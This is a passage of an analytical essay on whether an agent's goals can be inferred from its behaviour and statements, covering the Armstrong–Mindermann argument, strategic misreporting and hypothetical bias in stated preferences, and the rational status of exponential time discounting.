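- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Another pair is more disturbing because it is as detailed as the right one. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

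(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a woman takes her medicine because she wants to be well and is fairly competent, her behaviour also fits a woman who wants to be ill and gets it wrong just as consistently. The second explanation puts a minus sign on both her utility function and her way of choosing, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes her. Simplicity therefore gives no principled reason to prefer either explanation, and this part of the argument holds however complex human goals are. If shorter programs are more probable, a difference of ten bits can make one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other. But which one is shorter may depend on the programming language, for instance on whether it has a short command for maximising or for minimising.

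A functionalist has a good answer to the case of the opposite goal. If a state reliably leads someone to avoid illness, then it is an aversion to illness, whatever sign an observer writes in front of it. Engineers often design machines to minimise some quantity, and nobody concludes that the machines want more of it. This answer rules out the woman who always gets it wrong, but it assumes that goals tend to produce what they are goals for. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They claim that an observer needs some, which is compatible with this one being reasonable. The functionalist's assumption also leaves a lot undecided, such as whether the smoker's daily packet reflects a goal or a lapse, since either could produce what she does on most days.

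A critic on LessWrong objected that the argument would discredit physics too. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could instead posit an empty universe with a single law that lists everything that happens. If physicists can still use simplicity to find the right laws, an observer might be able to use it to find the right goals. The critic also pointed out that the sensible pair may be the shortest way of producing the person's behaviour, since the absurd pairs have to include some program for π, and the shortest such program might work by combining her goals with her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal reasons against this and present their conclusion about the sensible pair's complexity as a conjecture. They argue, for instance, that a sensible pair has to specify how far each bias goes, including why irrelevant numbers shift people's offers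 for chocolate more than for wine.

Armstrong replied that physicists who could predict everything, including what would happen in situations that never arise, would have solved their problem, but someone who could predict everything a person would do would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains the difference by purpose, since people who attribute preferences in this sense want to know what to satisfy and may already be able to predict behaviour. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* adds that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from another source.

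The critic is right that this last point does not prove the conjecture. A short program can contain information that its output lacks, and if the brain combines goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may combine them too. But the observer would still have to decide which part of the program to call the goal. The reply about physics is therefore better, because it holds even if choosing the simplest program identifies the correct mechanism.

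Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how knowing an agent's mechanism can help identify its goals. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. She is rational in both cases, though her goals are exact opposites. An observer who can inspect her decision procedure can tell which goal she has by checking whether she calls when the odds calculated from the cards favour her or when Bob's face suggests that she will lose. The observer must also know which parts of the procedure represent cards, faces and winning.

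### What a statement can add

An observer could also ask Alice what she wants. He could ask the man with the tickets how likely he thinks rain is. If the man sincerely answers 50%, money must be worth more to him in the rain. Economists who accept only choices as evidence can't use that answer. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, takes the opposite view that true probabilities are primitive and "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

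Statements can in principle do even more than break ties. Researchers who train AI systems often show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who makes more mistakes the closer two clips are in value, with the chance of preferring the second given by

e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards in the clips. With unlimited answers about clips of every length, and β known, the observer can recover the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. Not even a potential is left free. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because her answers would give only the order of the clips and not the distances between them. The result relies on the exact form of the errors, and people's real errors are unlikely to have it.

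Without some assumption about errors, a person's statements are just more behaviour. An observer can include everything a woman would say in her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem then applies to the larger policy. If she says she wants to be well, she could want to be well and be speaking accurately, or she could want to be ill and consistently err in both what she says and what she does.

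The assumption that links reports to preferences can be quite weak. Suppose an observer thinks two goals are equally likely, and the woman says she has the first. If such reports are right 80% of the time, the odds become four to one in favour of the first goal. If they are right half the time, the odds stay even, and if they are right only 20% of the time, the odds become four to one in favour of the second. He can't work out this percentage from a record of her words and actions alone, because he would first need to know which of her statements matched her goals.

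In practice, people test someone's reports of her preferences in cases where they already agree about what she wants. If she says she would rather have ten dollars than five, hardly anyone doubts her, and she will usually take the ten. An observer who finds her reports reliable in many such cases has some reason to trust them in harder ones. But to trust what she says about the year 3011, he has to assume that she knows her preferences about people she will never meet roughly as well as she knows those about money.

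## Whether a rational agent would state its preferences truthfully

An agent can know exactly what it wants and still say something else. For example, a woman who would pay up to $200 for a rug tells the dealer that she won't go above $120, hoping to get it for less.

A statement is an act, so expected utility theory applies to it as it does to any other act. For each thing m that the agent could say, it weighs its listeners' possible responses r by their probabilities:

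EU(m) = P(r₁ | m) × u(r₁, m) + P(r₂ | m) × u(r₂, m) + …

The agent then says whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose the woman would pay up to $200 for the rug, and the dealer would charge her $200 if she admitted it. If she claims a limit of $120, there is a 70% chance that he accepts it, and otherwise she leaves without the rug. Counting utility in dollars, she gains nothing by telling the truth and an expected 0.7 × $80 = $56 by lying. The utilities in the formula depend on m as well as r because an agent may also care about what it says. If the woman would give up more than $56 to avoid lying, she tells the truth.

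The axioms of expected utility theory allow an agent to value honesty but don't require it to be honest. An expected-utility maximiser's statements are therefore a reliable guide to its utility function only when telling the truth serves its other aims or when it values honesty enough. If nothing depends on its answer and it doesn't care about honesty, it is indifferent between all answers, and the theory doesn't determine which one it will give.

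This weakens PhilGoetz's concession about the agent that declares it cares more about the far future than about tomorrow. The declaration is evidence of that preference only if an agent without the preference would be less likely to make it. An agent that wanted money or approval from people who care about the far future might say the same thing.

### What free talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an agent can communicate when its interests differ from its listener's and its messages don't directly affect either one's payoff. In the model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

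Suppose a university department knows how much a new laboratory is worth to it, but the dean knows only that any value from 0 to 100 thousand dollars is equally likely. The dean wants to grant exactly what the laboratory is worth, while the department wants 10 thousand more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants. If the dean believed whatever the department said, a department whose laboratory was worth 50 thousand would say 60 thousand. If he subtracted 10 thousand, it would say 70 thousand, and if he subtracted 20 thousand, it would say 80 thousand. Whatever fixed amount he subtracted, the department would add 10 thousand more than that to the true value, so he can't rely on an exact figure.

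The dean can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose the department says only whether its figure is below 30 or above it, and the dean grants the average of the range, which is 15 or 65. A department at exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it has no preference between them. Departments with lower figures prefer 15 and those with higher figures prefer 65, so none gains by lying. If the department wanted only 5 thousand extra, it could credibly report one of three ranges. If it wanted 25 thousand extra or more, it could convey nothing, and the dean would grant 50 whatever it said.

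Sobel and Crawford proved that whenever neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. Sobel and Crawford also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver can do better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. So an observer may learn roughly how much a self-interested agent wants something, but a utility function requires more exact answers, such as the 70% at which the hot man was indifferent between a shower and the gamble.

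A partial dislike of lying can change this. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extended the model to senders who can also send messages that carry a penalty if falsified, and a bad conscience is one such penalty. Suppose the department minds exaggerating as much as it minds a grant that misses its target by the same amount. If the dean believed its figure, it would exaggerate by 5, halfway between honesty and the 10 it wants. If he subtracted 5, it would exaggerate by 7.5. This time the escalation slows and stops at 10. Once the department adds 10 and the dean subtracts 10, neither gains by changing. Every figure the department gives is then false, but the dean always learns the true one, as long as the department may name figures above 100. A listener can learn a speaker's preferences from false statements, but has to know what the speaker stands to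 gain and how much the speaker minds lying.

A speaker can also offer evidence that the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For example, a man who says he cares about the distant future can show receipts for his donations, but the receipts record his choices, and the listener still has to interpret them.

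### Votes and public opinions

Voting gives people another reason to misstate their preferences. Suppose nine friends vote on where to eat, and the restaurant with the most votes wins. Four like Thai food best, three like Indian best and two like Italian best. The five who prefer Indian or Italian all like Thai least. If everyone votes for their favourite, Thai wins with four votes. But if the two who prefer Italian vote for Indian, Indian wins with five, and they avoid the food they like least. Anyone who took their votes as sincere would wrongly conclude that they like Indian best.

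In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick a single winner from voters' rankings, without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter decides the result alone or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting. A voter may need to know a good deal about everyone else's ballots to tell when misreporting would help, and one who knows little may do best on average by being sincere. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, which is one argument for asking people in a survey to vote yes or no on a single programme at a stated cost.

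People also misstate their preferences to avoid trouble. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), by the economist Timur Kuran, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that actions reveal preferences. A man who joins a riot against the government trivially reveals that he would rather riot than not. But he may not want a new government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

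Public statements can therefore change completely while private opinions stay the same. For example, ten villagers might all dislike the mayor but praise him out of fear. Two of them would speak out if one other person already had. A third would need two others to speak first, a fourth would need three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. If one of the first two loses his fear and speaks out, the other will join him, and soon all ten will be denouncing the mayor.

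Kuran's rioter misleads an observer through his actions, so relying on actions instead of statements doesn't avoid the problem. The woman at the rug stall could also walk away at $150, expecting the dealer to call her back, and an observer who took this as a refusal would underestimate how much she values the rug. Both people mislead because they gain from giving a false impression. A secret ballot can remove such a gain while still asking people to state their preferences.

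### Making truth pay

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if an agent does best by reporting truthfully. A well-known example is the procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. A participant states the most she would pay for something, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She must buy at that price if it is no higher than her figure, and can't buy otherwise.

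Suppose a mug is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. Her expected gain depends on her bid as follows:

| Bid | Chance of buying | Average price if she buys | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 40% | $2 | 0.4 × $4 = $1.60 |
| $6 | 60% | $3 | 0.6 × $3 = $1.80 |
| $8 | 80% | $4 | 0.8 × $2 = $1.60 |

Suppose a mug is worth $6 to a buyer. She states a bid, the experimenter draws a price evenly from $0 to $10, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Bidding $8 instead of $6 changes the outcome only when the price falls between the two, which happens a fifth of the time. She then pays $7 on average for the mug, so the higher bid loses her 20 cents on average across all draws. Bidding $4 loses her the same amount, because when the price is between $4 and $6 she misses a purchase that would have gained her $1 on average. Bidding $6 is best because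 her bid decides whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. This holds however the experimenter draws the price, since a truthful bid does at least as well as any other at every possible price.

The reward for accuracy is small, however. With these prices, a bid of b gives an expected gain of 1.80 − (b − 6)²/20 dollars, so a bid that is off by a dollar lowers the expected gain by five cents. Someone who finds it tiring to work out how much she values a mug may reasonably settle for a rough figure. If the item for sale is itself a gamble, the random price makes the whole procedure a gamble over gambles. The argument for truthful bidding then relies on the independence axiom, which people often violate.

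*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes other procedures that work on the same principle. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a winner cannot lower the price by bidding less. Researchers can also ask people to make many choices among products and then carry out one at random. Because any choice might be the one carried out, participants have a reason to take them all seriously.

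The ranking device that Savage credited to Wallis also rewards truthful answers. The hot man ranks the options, two are drawn at random, and he gets the one he ranked higher. With the earlier utilities of 1 for a swim, 0.7 for a shower and 0 for a beer, an honest ranking gets him a swim in two of the three possible draws and a shower in the other, for an average of 0.9. Ranking the shower above the swim would lower his average to 0.8, and ranking the beer above the shower would lower it to about 0.67. Savage noted that the man must think each pair has a real chance of being drawn, and that learning which pair was drawn must not change his preferences, as it might if he were superstitious. Savage later saw the economist Maurice Allais use the same device.

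The man's ranking shows only the order of his preferences, but the experimenter can narrow down the utility of a shower by adding gambles between a swim and a beer to the list. With enough gambles, an agent that obeys the axioms can state its utility function to any desired precision, and it has a reason to state it truthfully.

These procedures only work if the experimenter can deliver what the participant chooses. Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that companies often resort to hypothetical questions because the product doesn't exist yet. The problem is greater for outcomes in the year 3011. An experimenter can sell a participant a donation to a fund for the distant future, but her bid will also reflect her satisfaction from giving and her doubts about whether the fund will last.

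### What people say they would pay

Habit, conscience and limited patience affect what real people say, so theory alone can't establish how much their stated preferences differ from their actual ones. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. They call the gap hypothetical bias.

John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, objected that some of these studies had used different methods for the hypothetical and real valuations, which could produce a gap. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to real payments was still 2.60,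 but the median was only 1.35, because a few very large ratios, one of them as high as 25, had raised the mean.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the gap grew with the amount stated. Their model predicts almost no exaggeration when people state $10 and twofold exaggeration when they state $32.50. Part of this pattern may arise because exaggerating itself raises the stated amount.

Later reviews drew on more data. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, pooled 131 studies. Hu put the average ratio of stated to real payments at about two in an interview for Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons from 87 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a smaller average overstatement,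 21%, in 77 studies of consumer goods and services. The typical overstatement seems to be between a fifth and a half, although some surveys are wrong by far more. Even the real payments are usually made in experiments, where people may know that someone is watching.

The theory predicts that strategic lying would cause errors in both directions, so the gap isn't clear evidence of it. Someone who wants a coast protected, and expects officials to count her answer but never bill her, should exaggerate. A shopper who thinks a company will use her answer to set its prices should understate, though she might exaggerate if she thinks the company is deciding whether to make the product at all. If strategy explained most of the gap, we might expect much more exaggeration about public goods than about private ones. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratios are almost the same, 1.39 for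 public goods and 1.41 for private ones. Earlier reviews disagree about which kind of good produces more exaggeration, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. People may also exaggerate because they forget their other expenses when no money is at stake, or because they like to sound generous.

Researchers can shrink the gap without making anyone pay. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, warning people that respondents tend to overstate reduced the gap by 41%, stressing the importance of honest answers reduced it by 95%, and asking people afterwards how certain they were reduced it by 99%. The 99% figure may partly reflect a well-chosen cutoff, because researchers commonly count an uncertain "yes" as a "no" and can choose how much certainty to require. Atozou and colleagues report a smaller improvement from such techniques in general, with a median ratio of 1.08 in the comparisons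 that used them and 1.58 in the others.

Some recent experiments have found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes, possibly because participants don't always believe that the stakes are hypothetical. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* reports on a game in which one person decides how to split money with another. In a separate study of 299 people, many who read the standard instructions for hypothetical payment still expected real money. Only an explicit statement that the money was not real cleared up the confusion.

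Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, also cautions that hypothetical stakes can distort a measured treatment effect even when they don't change the average answer. Suppose people offer $4 for a jar of honey whether or not they have to pay. An experimenter might conclude that real money is unnecessary and use hypothetical questions to study the effect of a "sustainable" label. But the label might add 50 cents to real offers and $1.50 to hypothetical ones, which the first test could not have revealed. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and another factor. The bias in the average answer was often a poor guide to the bias in that factor's effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

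### Survey answers and secret ballots

Surveys can also correctly estimate how different factors affect people's choices even when they get the average choice wrong. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, education, country of origin and command of the language. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared the results of these votes with survey answers. In 2014, they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to decide on invented applicants whose characteristics varied at random.

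In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. People might well hide such a preference from an interviewer, yet the best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, reproduced the penalty almost exactly. Across 21 effects of applicants' characteristics, its estimates differed from those in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most.

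The other designs did worse. Respondents who read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, the format closest to the real leaflets, did not clearly penalize applicants from any country. Of these respondents, 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best design. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two people made respondents pay more attention. This is plausible, but accepting everyone is also a good way to seem tolerant, and having to compare two people may make that harder to do. A separate sample of students and university staff showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so the results also depend heavily on who is asked.

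Even the best survey design predicted that voters would reject only 21% of the actual applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Respondents revealed fairly accurately which applicants they preferred to others, but not how favourably they had to view an applicant before accepting one. Someone trying to infer a utility function could therefore learn a good deal from such a survey about how characteristics compare, but would need other evidence to find the threshold for accepting an applicant.

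### Written instructions against past choices

In both kinds of study, people may give misleading answers because they don't want to tell the truth or because they can't put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, largely removed the first reason. They asked 267 American adults to choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonuses could depend on the AI's choices, so anyone who wrote misleading instructions risked losing money.

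The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's new choices from either that person's earlier choices or the written instructions. It was right 74% of the time with the earlier choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices could be as useful as the instructions, provided they came from the less obvious pairs. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

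Participants' instructions seem to have fallen short because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, a copy of Claude that followed them was right 73% of the time, about as often as one that saw the choices. So words could convey nearly all the useful information in the choices. But Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants', and they referred to expected value much more often. Both methods were less accurate for people whose choices violated the independence axiom more often, and accuracy fell more with instructions. This may be because someone whose preferences fit expected utility theory has less to explain.

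The test favours choices in one respect, because it scores both methods by how well they predict further choices of the same kind. If a participant wrote down a rule she sincerely endorsed and then broke it because she was tired, that counted against her instructions.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and written instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked participants to decide whether the AI should use their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

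## Whether expected utility theory says how much to care about the future

None of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms involves time, so the steady discount rate in PhilGoetz's claim must come from somewhere else. If the claim is right, an agent that maximises expected utility with such a rate cannot care a great deal about the year 3011. If an honest agent that knew its own mind said it did care that much, we would then have reason to doubt either the statement or the agent's rationality without observing its behaviour.

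### Utility over whole histories

The outcomes in the theory can be anything the agent has preferences about, including complete histories of the world. If a rule gives every history a finite number, then ranking gambles over histories by their average number obeys all four axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It satisfies continuity and independence because mixing two gambles mixes their averages in the same proportions. The rule might count only the happiness of people alive in 3011, count every year equally, or count only next week.

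PhilGoetz replied that an agent of the first kind has no discount function. As far as he knew, every rational agent anyone had discussed had a utility function for the state of the world at a moment and a separate function for how much each moment counts. Many models have that structure, but the theorem doesn't require it.

The structure also has odd consequences. *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven years, each with a utility of 1, with a life of a single year with a utility of 10. Adding the yearly utilities favours the long life by 11 to 10. If the zero of the scale is arbitrary, subtracting 2 from every yearly figure should make no difference, but it reverses the order, giving the long life −11 and the short one 8. Averaging avoids this reversal but is no better, because it favours extending a life of six years at 10 by one miserable year at −5 (an average of 7.9)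 over extending it by three tolerable years at 3 (an average of 7.7). Someone could have any of these preferences, but rationality doesn't seem to require them. The alternative is to let the utility of a whole sequence express how the agent ranks it against others, without assuming that this utility is a sum of anything.

### The model Samuelson added

Economists nevertheless usually work with a sum. In the discounted utility model, the value of a stream of consumption x₀, x₁, x₂, … is

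U = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …

where u gives the utility of one period's consumption and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, each year's utility counts for 90% as much as the utility of the year before. This is exponential discounting, and when the reduction is for lateness alone, it expresses pure time preference. Three assumptions go into the formula: that the periods contribute separately, that u is the same in all of them, and that δ is constant.

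Samuelson published the model in 1937, a year before his paper on revealed preference. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet 2021) shows that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility. When a person spreads a sum of money over several years, an observer who knows the interest rate and the person's discount rate can work out from the spending how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". At the end of the paper he warned of "serious limitations", and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum. He also wrote that the idea of drawing ethical conclusions about policy from his investigation "deserves the impatience of modern economists" (quoted in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*). Frank Ramsey had used discounting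 in 1928 and considered it "ethically indefensible".

Even when the model fits, an observer may not be able to infer the discount rate from an agent's choices. Suppose someone is always indifferent between a payment now and one 21% larger in two years, such as 100 now and 121 then. If her utility is proportional to money, δ is about 0.91, because 121 × 0.91² ≈ 100. If her utility is the square root of the amount, δ is about 0.95, because 11 × 0.95² ≈ 10. Fievet traces the general result to Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, who showed in 1982 that the same preferences over single dated payments fit many pairs of a discount rate and a utility function. Choices between whole streams of payments can identify the discount rate, but only if the agent really does add up discounted utility across periods.

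### Koopmans's axioms

In Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, discounting no longer looks like a convenience. Koopmans did for time roughly what von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for gambles. He considered an agent that ranks endless programmes of consumption, and he imposed five conditions, here in plain words:

1. Continuity. A slight change to a programme changes its utility only slightly.
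2. Sensitivity. A change in the first period alone can make a difference.
3. Non-complementarity. How the agent ranks options for the first period doesn't depend on what comes later, or the other way round.
4. Stationarity. If two programmes have the same first period, the agent ranks them as it would if that period were dropped and everything else came one period sooner.
5. Boundedness. There is a best programme and a worst one.

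Koopmans proved that an agent that meets these conditions must be impatient, at least over broad classes of programmes. The reason is easiest to see when the agent's total utility is a sum over periods. If improving the first period from bad to good adds 1 to total utility, then by stationarity the same improvement adds δ in the second period, δ² in the third, and so on. If δ were 1 or more, improving every period would add at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. But the best programme has a finite utility, so δ must be less than 1.

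So impatience follows partly from what the conditions assume about endless futures. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) makes this clearer by repairing Koopmans' proof, which had unintentionally ruled out unbounded utility. It replaces the assumption of a best and a worst programme with a condition called tail robustness. Under this condition, an agent that prefers a programme to some constant level of consumption must still prefer it after that constant level replaces everything beyond a sufficiently distant date. With a slightly stronger independence condition, this yields the discounted sum and a single value of δ. But an agent that cares most about how the universe ends violates tail robustness, so using the theorem against it would be circular, because the theorem already assumes that the remote future matters little.

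Stationarity is also open to doubt. For the next three dinners, a woman who likes variety may prefer fish, then vegetables, then fish to vegetables, then fish, then vegetables. But if she is certain to eat fish tonight, she may prefer the second sequence starting tomorrow, to avoid having fish twice in a row. These preferences violate stationarity, yet they seem sensible. Stationarity also doesn't follow from the axioms for gambles. Epstein (1983) worked with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over time and had to impose it as a separate postulate.

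### The argument from changing one's mind

Most people who regard exponential discounting as a requirement of reason rely on a proof in Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Take a woman who gives utility t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). She would rather have 100 units of utility now than 150 in a year, because 150 × ½ is only 75. But she would rather have 150 in eleven years than 100 in ten. If her weights always run from the present, she will reverse that second preference:

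| When she compares them | 100 in year 10 | 150 in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/12 = 12.5 |
| Year 9 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 |
| Year 10 | 100 | 150/2 = 75 |

She spends nine years planning to wait for the larger amount, and then takes the smaller one. She has learned nothing new, and her preferences about rewards at any given delay have not changed.

An exponential discounter never reverses herself this way. With a factor of 0.6, her choice in year 0 is between 100 × 0.6¹⁰ and 150 × 0.6¹¹. Dividing both by 0.6¹⁰ leaves 100 against 90, which is also the choice she faces in year 10. Strotz proved that if weights depend on distance from the present, only exponential weights guarantee that a person who reconsiders her plan will stick to it. This case, which he called the harmony case, includes δ = 1, because someone who gives all dates equal weight also has no reason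 to reverse herself. The proof therefore restricts the shape of the weights but doesn't determine the discount rate.

At every moment, the ranking of the woman in the table satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which apply to one ranking at one time and don't require the next year's ranking to match. The usual complaint against her is that others can exploit her. Suppose she has a claim to 100 units in year 10. In year 0 she will pay a little to exchange it for 150 in year 11, and in year 10 she will pay a little to change back. She ends up with her original claim, minus two fees. The collector who bought back her own stamp lost money in a similar way, but her preferences were circular at a single moment.

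Whether she is irrational is therefore a separate question. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" about a person in conflict with herself over time, provided she takes the conflict into account. She can bind herself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that she will actually carry out. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that non-exponential discounters must wage war on their future selves, a commenter replied that two people with different goals don't have to fight, and that a person's earlier and later selves can bargain too.

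*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* questions how much the threat of exploitation proves. A trader could in principle profit from someone who discounts by 5% every year except one, when she discounts by 4.99%, but only if he knew about the odd year and was waiting for it. People also change their preferences for ordinary reasons, such as coming to like coffee ice cream more than chocolate. A ban on all preference reversals would rule out these changes too, so it should apply only to reversals explained by nothing but the passing of time.

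### Weights tied to the calendar

In the 2011 discussion, PhilGoetz called exponential discounting "provably the only self-consistent solution". This leaves out a condition of the proof. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that people often run together:

- Stationarity: seen from today, the ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far away they both are.
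- Time invariance: the agent ranks payments at given distances in the same way whatever today's date is.
- Time consistency: the agent's ranking of two payments on fixed dates doesn't change as time passes.

Any two of these imply the third. A time-consistent agent therefore needs stationary preferences only if it is also time invariant.

Suppose the woman keeps her weights of 1/(1 + t) but always counts t from year 0. In year 10 she still gives that year a weight of 1/11 and the next a weight of 1/12, so she still compares 9.1 with 12.5 and waits as she planned. She never reverses a plan, even though her discounting isn't exponential. But her choices depend on the date, since in year 0 she would not have waited a year for 150 and in year 10 she will.

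Caring about dates can be reasonable. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which he may value more because the date is close or because it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, its weight stays the same as the day approaches. His formula allows for this by letting the utility of consumption depend on the date, so his proof applies only to the weight that comes from distance in time. A commenter on the 2011 post similarly wrote that the proof covers agents that keep resetting their weights relative to the present, and that an agent able to redesign itself could adopt a fixed schedule instead.

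*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* applies the distinction to societies. Suppose two equal partners discount by annual factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and average their weights. The averages for the first four years are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.43. These don't fall by a constant factor, so if the partners restart the series each year, they will keep revising their joint plans. If they always count from the year they founded the partnership, they won't, but the more patient partner's concerns will dominate their later decisions. Neither partner is irrational, and revealed preference doesn't determine which arrangement their joint preferences should follow.

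Halevy also tested the three properties with students in Vancouver. On the first day, they chose between $100 immediately and various amounts in a week, then between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. A draw decided which students would be paid from these choices. Of 117 students, 56 made time-consistent choices, and 15 of those had violated stationarity. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had satisfied stationarity, so their first-day choices did not indicate that they would be inconsistent. A second experiment with 59 students had similar results. So a questionnaire answered at one sitting cannot show that someone will go back on her plans.

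Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, accepts the distinction but finds a hidden assumption in the theorem. Suppose a man likes wine now and then, but not on consecutive days. He had none yesterday, so he wants some today. He knows he will have some in nine days, so he doesn't want any in ten. When the tenth day arrives, he still doesn't want any. He is time consistent, but he violates stationarity. He also seems to violate time invariance, since he wants wine "today" on one date and not on the other, even though his attitude to wine hasn't changed. Schwarz concludes that the definitions only work if preferences for one day don't depend on what happens on other days. If utility belongs to whole histories, including their past, preferences for one day often will depend on other days.

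*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to rebuild the case for exponential discounting from the idea that time as such doesn't matter. It identifies time consistency with indifference to which moment is *now*, and time invariance with indifference to the calendar date. Together these conditions imply stationarity, but they allow any discount rate, including zero and rates that favour later goods. To force the rate to zero, one must also assume that the delay between two goods doesn't matter. A buyer who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer the red car even if it came in a hundred years and the blue one came at once. An economist who accepts any consistent set of preferences has no grounds to require this.

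### The calculation of 2011, corrected

PhilGoetz also had a mathematical argument, which takes the discount rate as given. He imagined a civilisation that starts at the centre of the galaxy, expands at the speed of light, and gets utility in proportion to the stars it has reached. The galaxy is roughly a disc, so the number of stars grows with the square of the time, and utility in year t is about 120t². (He left out a term for the thinning of stars towards the edge, which favours the future.) He made the weight of utility halve every ten years, because investments double in about that time. The present value of year t is then

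120t² × e^(−at), with a = ln 2/10 ≈ 0.069

Adding up all years from now to infinity gives 120 × 2/a³, or about 721,000. The share that comes by year T is

1 − e^(−aT) × (1 + aT + (aT)²/2)

| By year | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 67.3% |
| 100 | 96.9% |
| 200 | 99.99% |

The post reported the first of these figures the wrong way round. Leaving aside the factor of 120, the total is 6,006, of which 5,805 comes after year 10. PhilGoetz took 5,805 for the first decade's contribution and concluded that everything later amounts to 3.3% of the total, but that is the first decade's share. An agent with these preferences would care most about the period around year 29 and would willingly give up much of the present decade for the sake of that period.

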